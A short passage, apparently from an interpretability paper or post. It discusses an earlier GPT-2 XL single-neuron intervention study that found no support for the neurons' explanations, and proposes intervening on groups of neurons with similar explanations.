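This complicates the earlier test by Huang and colleagues, who changed single neurons in GPT-2 XL and found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. The explanations may have been wrong, or other neurons may have carried the same information. Changing groups of neurons with similar explanations would help show which.
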